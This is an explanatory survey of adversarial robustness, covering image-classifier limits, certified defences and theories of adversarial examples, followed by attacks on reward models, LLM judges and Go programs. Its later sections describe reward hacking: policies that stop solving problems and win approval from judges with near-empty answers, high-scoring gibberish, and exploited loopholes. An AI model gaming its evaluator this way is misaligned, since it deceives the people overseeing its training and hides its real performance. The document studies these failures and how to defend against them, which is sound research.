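Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set the current CIFAR-10 record and estimated how far the same methods could go. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss with

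L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E is a floor that scaling can't remove. In two of the three versions of the formula, some of the constants also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are.

The fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with perfectly realistic synthetic images. The study estimates human performance at about 90% too, and matching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. The study's record-setting network took a little over 10²¹. This is an extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude for one family of architectures, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it suggests that robustness at this level needs better methods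 as well as more compute. Using compute better already helps. At the previous record holder's training budget, a network with less than a third of its parameters, trained on more data, scored about one point higher.

To see why the curve levels off below 100%, the researchers examined the 2,629 attacked test images, out of 10,000, that their record network got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify them. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced an object of another class, which fooled most of the people as well as the network. Some others no longer showed anything clear.

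Such images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because a person no longer judges them as before. A network that matched human judgement perfectly would be scored as wrong on them. Excluding the invalid images raises the record network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

The average person would score about 90.5% on the full attacked test set, assuming that people correctly classify every image that the network does. This is close to the predicted ceiling, but some of the agreement may be luck, because the sample of people was tiny, they misread some unaltered images, and AutoAttack would produce different images against a different network. The more important result is that people could still recognise most of the remaining 1,902 images, so about 19% of the test set consists of real adversarial examples for the most robust network available.

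### Proofs for individual images

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certified robustness methods give a lower bound by proving that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, can alter the network's answer.

One way to prove that a network resists small changes to an input is to pass ranges through it instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a is 0.5 and b is 0.2, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.03. The output is then between 0.71 and 0.89. Repeating this for every layer gives a range for each class's final score. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within the limit can succeed. The ranges grow from layer to layer and soon become too wide to be useful, so developers have to train networks to keep them narrow.

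RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table includes one verifiably robust network, with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. But its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.7%.

Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the top class has a probability of at least p, which is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an L2 size below

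R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p.

The worst case is a flat decision boundary. If the noisy copies fall on the correct side of it with probability p, the image is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary. Moving the image by less than this distance therefore leaves more than half of the copies on the correct side, whatever the boundary's shape.

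For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat, with pixels between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.25, if the network classifies 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies as "cat", we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. If p were 0.9, R would be 0.32, and if p were one half or less, there would be no guarantee.

This guarantee covers every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. It is weaker against L-infinity attacks, because many small changes add up to a large L2 size. Changing each of the 3,072 pixel values by about 2.7 on the 0-to-255 scale gives an L2 size of 0.58, but the benchmark allows changes of up to 8. Covering those would require an R of about 1.74. With σ = 0.25, p would have to be so close to 1 that no realistic number of samples could establish it, and with much more noise the network can hardly recognize the cat.

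Smoothing lets developers meet the nearby standard one input at a time, by proving (with a small, known chance of error) that the model's answer doesn't change within a stated distance of that input. The proof shows only that the answer is stable, so a wrong answer can be certified too. Developers also have to repeat the proof for every input, and it doesn't cover inputs far from the ones tested.

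### How large a smooth network has to be

Mądry and colleagues found that networks need much more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images. The boundary between classes can be simple if it only has to separate the original images, but it may have to bend much more to separate the boxes of permitted changes around them too. As they widened their networks, the worst-case training loss fell.

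In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a general result of this kind. Suppose there are n training examples with d dimensions each, and a network with p parameters fits them. (This p is unrelated to the probability above.) Leaving out constants and logarithms, the network's greatest steepness L satisfies

L ≥ √(nd/p).

Fitting n labels takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes roughly nd, where d is the number of values in each input. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. For a network that fits them, L, the most its output can change per unit change in its input, would be at least about 55 with 50,000 parameters and at least about 10 with 1.5 million. L could fall to about 1 only with about 154 million parameters.

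In the proof, one fixed function of steepness L has a chance of about e^(−nd/L²) of fitting the random part of n labels, because in high dimensions a smooth function is nearly constant across most inputs. A network with p parameters can produce roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so p has to be at least about nd/L² for at least one of them to fit the data.

The theorem makes three main assumptions:

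- The inputs come from a distribution, or a mixture of a few, on which smooth functions really are nearly constant. This property, called isoperimetry, holds for high-dimensional spheres and normal distributions. Real images may behave as if d were much smaller, which would lower the required size.
- The labels contain some noise, and the network fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow, so it has memorised some of it.
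- The network's output changes gradually as its weights change, and the weights are not enormous. Without this condition, a function with very few parameters could encode the whole dataset.

The result gives a size that is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since CIFAR-10 networks with more than 154 million parameters still have adversarial examples. Developers can also avoid the requirement by training networks that don't memorise noise. In the runs that Bartoldson and colleagues used for their formula, networks saw almost every image only once, so they had little chance to memorise any. In Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, the network was robust until it began to memorise the wrong labels.

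### What explains the remaining errors

The linearity hypothesis fits this record worst. Goodfellow and colleagues expected robust networks to be highly non-linear. But penalizing curvature, which makes a network more linear around each image, produced a network that RobustBench lists at 38.5% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. A network trained with a local-linearity penalty is listed at 52.8%, compared with 0% for ordinary training. These results are still consistent with the later version of the hypothesis, under which the remaining errors would come from slopes that are still too steep.

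The results also count against the strong claim about texture. All the leading networks use adversarial training or build on a network that did. Geirhos and colleagues' networks appear in RobustBench's table for image corruptions, where training on restyled and ordinary photographs together raised accuracy from 39.5% to 45.8%. A defender of the claim would have to attribute the remaining errors to some other fine detail that robust networks still use.

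The evidence for boundary tilting is mixed. Extra data has produced large gains, as we would expect if overfitting caused much of the problem. But Tanay and Griffin conjecture that most adversarial examples come from useless tilting. If so, the right penalty should remove them without reducing accuracy, and nobody has found such a penalty for these networks. In their terms, many of the remaining errors would be type 1, where the tilt helps with ordinary images.

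According to the off-manifold account, the errors remain because the training attacks cover too little of the space around the data. This fits the slow improvement from adding more images. The loss of ordinary accuracy is harder to explain on this account, because ignoring directions that carry no information shouldn't reduce accuracy. The dimpled manifold model explains that loss better, since deeper dimples need sharper bends in the decision boundary. It also fits the sharp drop in the MNIST network's accuracy when attacks are slightly larger than those used in training.

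The most direct explanation for the loss of accuracy comes from Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which adversarial training makes the network give up fragile patterns that really do predict the label. The remaining errors would come from patterns that an attacker can still reverse within the limit. Ordinary and robust accuracy have also risen together, which fits this account if larger datasets let networks find robust patterns to replace the fragile ones, but the account didn't predict how far this could go.

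Under the superposition explanation, the remaining errors come from features that still overlap. Nobody has measured this overlap in the networks with record scores, so those scores are not evidence for or against the explanation.

The oversized-region account fits Reznik and colleagues' pictures well, because even the most robust networks' class regions have far more dimensions than the natural images of a class. However, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* measures only images that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9, and robust networks typically give 0.6 to 0.7 to the photographs they classify correctly. The measured regions therefore leave out most real photographs and may be a poor guide to the errors that remain near those photographs.

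## What attacks on reward models and AI judges show about the explanations

All the explanations so far, and most of the evidence for and against them, came from work on image classifiers. Reward models and AI judges also give high scores to bad inputs that an attacker or a training process has optimised. But text differs from images in relevant ways, so similar-looking failures may have different causes.

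### From pixels to answers

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an attacker can run PGD on those numbers, but most points between embeddings don't correspond to any text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that earlier work had not studied PGD as a way to make reward models robust.

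There is also no agreed way to measure how small a change to a text is. Adding the single word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, and a good paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing nearly every word. To apply the nearby standard, developers have to choose between counting edits and comparing meanings, and comparing meanings requires a person or another fallible model.

A reward model gives a score instead of a class, so it has no decision boundary of its own. Comparing two answers creates one, the surface where R(y₁) − R(y₂) = 0, and explanations of adversarial examples based on decision boundaries could apply to it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, define a successful attack as a pair of answers that the reward model and the intended standard rank in opposite orders. But an answer's score can keep rising after the ranking flips,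 whereas a classifier's error is complete once an input crosses the boundary.

Finally, the policy in training does the searching, and for that it needs only the evaluator's scores, not its gradients.

### Over-optimised reward models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of this search in 2022. Human judgement is expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in its place. They had the gold model label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimised answers against the smaller models. A small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

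When they simply picked the highest-scoring of n answers, the gold score G approximately followed

G = d(α − βd).

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the policy's usual output. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Picking the best of 100 answers gives a d of about 1.9, and picking the best of a million gives about 3.6.

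If answer quality and the small model's errors were normally distributed and independent of each other, the errors would slow the rise of the gold score but never reverse it. The gold score's fall therefore suggests that the highest scores go disproportionately to bad answers, but it doesn't show what those answers have in common.

### Small rewrites that change the ranking

The closest counterpart to an image attack is a rewrite that preserves meaning. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, took pairs of answers from a standard test for reward models and altered them in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces around punctuation. Most of the rewrites treated both answers alike, so the better answer should still have scored higher. The rewrites fell into three groups, and each group lowered the accuracy of leading reward models, in some cases to below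 the 50% expected from guessing. Of the seven models that output scores directly, the one with the highest original accuracy was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 kinds of rewrite.

These rewrites are more like image corruptions than attacks, because nobody optimised them against a particular model. Wu and colleagues expect that optimised rewrites would do more damage.

Their maths test suggests that one cause is reliance on layout. In the original pairs, every correct solution presents its final result in one layout and every wrong solution uses another. Swapping the layouts reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account well, since the layout predicts which answer is right but can easily be changed without affecting whether the answer is right. The model still beat chance after the swap, so it wasn't relying on layout alone.

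To make a reward model more stable, Wu and colleagues trained it to minimise

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²,

where x is the prompt, s is the score in the training data, ỹ is a paraphrase of the answer y, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rules out a constant score, which would satisfy the second term perfectly. The table shows how often the models ranked the better answer first.

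| Type of prompt | Ordinary training, original text | Ordinary training, rewritten text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Accuracy on unaltered inputs fell, as it does with adversarially trained image networks. The penalty used only paraphrases, but it also helped with other rewrites, reducing the accuracy drop on chat prompts from 15.9 to 8.3 points. On safety prompts, it lowered accuracy even on rewritten text, probably because the training data contained no safety examples.

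### Judges that accept almost nothing

Other failures occur on inputs very different from an ordinary answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe one they discovered when a training run collapsed. Their judge, a language model with 72 billion parameters, compared each answer with a reference solution and replied yes or no. The model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only short phrases of the kind that introduce a solution, which the judge accepted.

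They then tested a range of judges on ten near-empty answers, including a blank space, punctuation marks and introductory phrases. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these answers on questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average over ten answers | Most successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
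| Claude-4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, larger judges were often easier to fool. Asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help, but removing the question from the judge's prompt did. A judge that sees the question may solve it and then grade its own solution, though the tests don't establish this.

The retraining data for the judge combined 160,000 ordinary examples with 20,000 model-written solutions that had been cut to their first sentence and labelled wrong. The retrained judge still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. But on a second set of questions, a larger judge retrained in the same way accepted one of the near-empty answers 5.1% of the time. That may be too often if a policy can try the same answer thousands of times.

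Some newer judges are much harder to fool with these patterns. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, on 14 known patterns. The model accepted one pattern on 1.5% of problems and another on 0.4%, and it never accepted the other 12.

### Which flaws a policy finds

A policy can exploit a flaw only if it writes answers that trigger that flaw. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a pattern's exposure as the share of the policy's answers that follow the pattern, multiplied by the share of those answers that the judge wrongly accepts. In every 256 answers, a policy gets about three undeserved rewards from a pattern that makes up 2% of its answers and fools the judge 60% of the time, but only about one from a pattern that makes up 0.5% and fools the judge 90% of the time.

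They trained a small language model on maths problems against seven judges. The model hardly ever produced the patterns on its own, so they first fine-tuned it on data that contained them. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model exploited the judge, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure. In only six of those runs was it also the pattern the judge accepted most readily.

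The policy exploited a judge only on hard problems. Their training method generates answers in groups of eight and compares the answers within each group. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer pushes the policy with a strength of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

This is about 1.9 when q is 0.2 and about 0.7 when q is 0.64. On a hard problem, the undeserved reward may be the only one in the group, so it has a large effect.

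Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to whether a policy would exploit a judge. Fine-tuning raised one judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in only one. When the researchers blocked the leading pattern, the policy usually exploited another. Without the added patterns, no policy exploited its judge within 300 steps. The experiments therefore predict which available flaw a policy finds first, but not how often a larger policy would discover one unaided.

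### Training reward models against an attacker

Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to find flaws in a target reward model, rewarding it for answers that the target scored highly and another reward model scored low. People compared these answers with ordinary ones and judged 79% to 100% of the attacks on three leading reward models successful. Replacing words with synonyms, which is closer to an image attack, succeeded only 13% to 20% of the time. But the synonym method was designed for older, weaker models, so a better method might narrow the gap.

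One of the three models gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with random text in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. The attacks hardly transferred between models, but the attacker's reward favoured answers that another model scored low, so the method selected against transfer. The low transfer is therefore only weak evidence that the attacks exploit accidents of training, like Nakkiran's bugs.

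The researchers then added about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to the training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, and its accuracy on a standard test rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. With images, by contrast, making a model more robust usually lowers its accuracy. One possible reason for the difference is that the attacker's answers were so far from ordinary ones that the reward model could learn to reject them without ignoring a useful cue.

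The remaining weaknesses are harder to measure. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* points out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test the new models against other standard attacks. Their method misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate. Their attacker also writes natural language, while the search that Zhang and colleagues used to find high-scoring gibberish isn't limited to natural language and needs only the target model's score.

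*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) gives some idea of which errors remain after a judge is hardened. In one comparison, an ordinary judge accepted 216 wrong answers during a training run, 200 of them completely empty, and a hardened judge accepted 11. Over ten such comparisons, the average number of wrong answers accepted fell from 655 to 42. The remaining answers were coherent but incorrect mathematics, and they still contained traces of the patterns used in the attack.

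### Go programs

Go offers a cleaner test because the rules determine whether a move was a mistake. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary that plays Go badly but beats KataGo by tricking it into misjudging a group of stones that forms a ring. The adversary also beats other superhuman programs. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tried three defences, then trained new attackers against each. It measured each program's look-ahead in "visits", the number of search steps per move.

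KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to its training. The original attack then stopped working, but Tseng and colleagues adapted it until it won 92% of games, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence. They also found an entirely different attack. Another adapted attack won 56% of games against a later version of KataGo with 65,536 visits.

The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo for nine rounds. The final program beat every earlier attacker in the series if it could search enough. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, then won 81% of games when the program searched with 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The last attacker in the series still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

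The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. An adapted attack won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, so convolutional networks aren't the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect that programs trained by playing against copies of themselves don't explore enough.

These attacks defeat the whole program, including its look-ahead search, so they are only indirect evidence about its value network. They show that errors can persist even where robustness need not conflict with ordinary skill, since perfect play would provide both. They also show that a successful defence against known attacks is weak evidence of robustness to new ones.

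### Matching failures to explanations

High-scoring gibberish fits the off-manifold account best, because ordinary preference data do little to determine its score. It also resembles the inputs in the enormous class regions described in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, but that paper measured only regions of images, so applying its result to text is an analogy. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) gives more direct evidence from process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. For one model, the high-scoring region around optimised tokens had 2.2 times the volume of the region around random ones. But we can't infer how many dimensions the whole region has from the volume around a few inputs. In the model with the largest regions, the high scores didn't transfer to new problems.

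It is harder to explain why judges accept near-empty answers. A judge might treat an introductory phrase as a predictive cue because it usually comes before a real solution, but that can't explain why judges accept a blank space. After Zhao and colleagues retrained their judge only on the opening sentences of solutions, it also stopped accepting blanks and punctuation. It seems to have learned that an answer needs content, rather than just unlearning one cue.

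Rewards for length and style fit Ilyas and colleagues' account of predictive features. Wu and colleagues note that people who label training data may more often prefer longer answers, and *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept wrong answers that are very long. But people can easily see length, unlike the features in image perturbations.

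Researchers could test this explanation by adapting the relabelling experiment. They would take the worse answer in each pair, alter it slightly until a reward model preferred it, and record it as the better answer. They would then train a new reward model only on these pairs. If the new model ranked unaltered pairs better than chance, the alterations would have to contain real information about what people prefer.

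Fluent wrong answers, such as the incorrect mathematics that got past the hardened judge, look like on-manifold errors, although those answers weren't entirely ordinary because they still carried traces of an attack. The Go positions are also ambiguous. They are legal but almost never arise when the program plays itself, so whether they count as on-manifold depends on whether the manifold includes all legal positions or only those typical of self-play.

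A test of the off-manifold account would need problems whose answers a program can check, like the crossing-curves task. One policy could write anything to fool the judge, while another could write only text to which a separate language model assigns about the same probability as ordinary answers. If the account is right, training the judge on more data should make the second policy's successes rare but leave the first with plenty of exploits. If the second policy kept succeeding, the judge's weaknesses would extend to realistic answers too.

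None of these experiments measures the steepness of a reward model, the tilt or dimples of its boundary, or the overlap between its features, so they provide little evidence for or against the explanations that depend on those properties.

### Whether to search for high scores at all

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that developers should avoid the need for a robust evaluator. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

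Turner criticizes a design in which one part of a system, the planner, is built only to propose plans that another part, the grader, rates highly. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, a plan it overestimates can score as well as one that would really produce diamonds. Turner thinks choosing a simpler goal would not help. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against a planner of similar ability, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter.

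Turner would prefer a system that values diamonds directly. It would still estimate the results of its plans and sometimes be wrong, but it would have a reason to avoid those errors. He compares a child who wants to work hard with one who wants his mother to think he works hard. As the children get cleverer, only the second has a reason to look for ways to fool his mother.

Training can still use reward models, because a policy can learn from scores without having high scores as its goal. But Zhao and colleagues' run shows that training can exploit a judge, because it reinforces whatever the judge accepts, whether or not the policy aims for approval.

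Critics reply that Turner's alternative also depends on good evaluation, but at an earlier stage. If developers sometimes reward a system for producing pictures of diamonds, it may come to value pictures, and will then pursue them as hard as it would have pursued diamonds. Turner answers that a system's values can be somewhat imperfect without disaster, because the system isn't searching for flaws in them. The critics say graders can be imperfect too, as long as the planner can't find their errors. This requirement, the search standard, becomes harder to meet as planners improve.

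The practical argument for robust evaluators is that developers can repair them. When a policy exploits a reward model, people can give the resulting answers low ratings and retrain the reward model on those ratings. How well this works depends on how many examples each repair takes and whether repairs eventually leave no flaws to exploit. Bukharin and colleagues stopped their own attack with two rounds of about 1,000 examples, but attacks on KataGo still worked after nine rounds.

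Developers can also limit how much a system optimises against each evaluator. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that a system is more likely to exploit an evaluator that supplies its training signal, and less likely to do so when its goal is largely independent of the evaluator's output. A developer could therefore train with one evaluator and keep another only for checking the result. Repeatedly discarding systems that fail the check and training new ones would still select for systems that exploit the second evaluator's errors, but far more slowly than training against that evaluator would.
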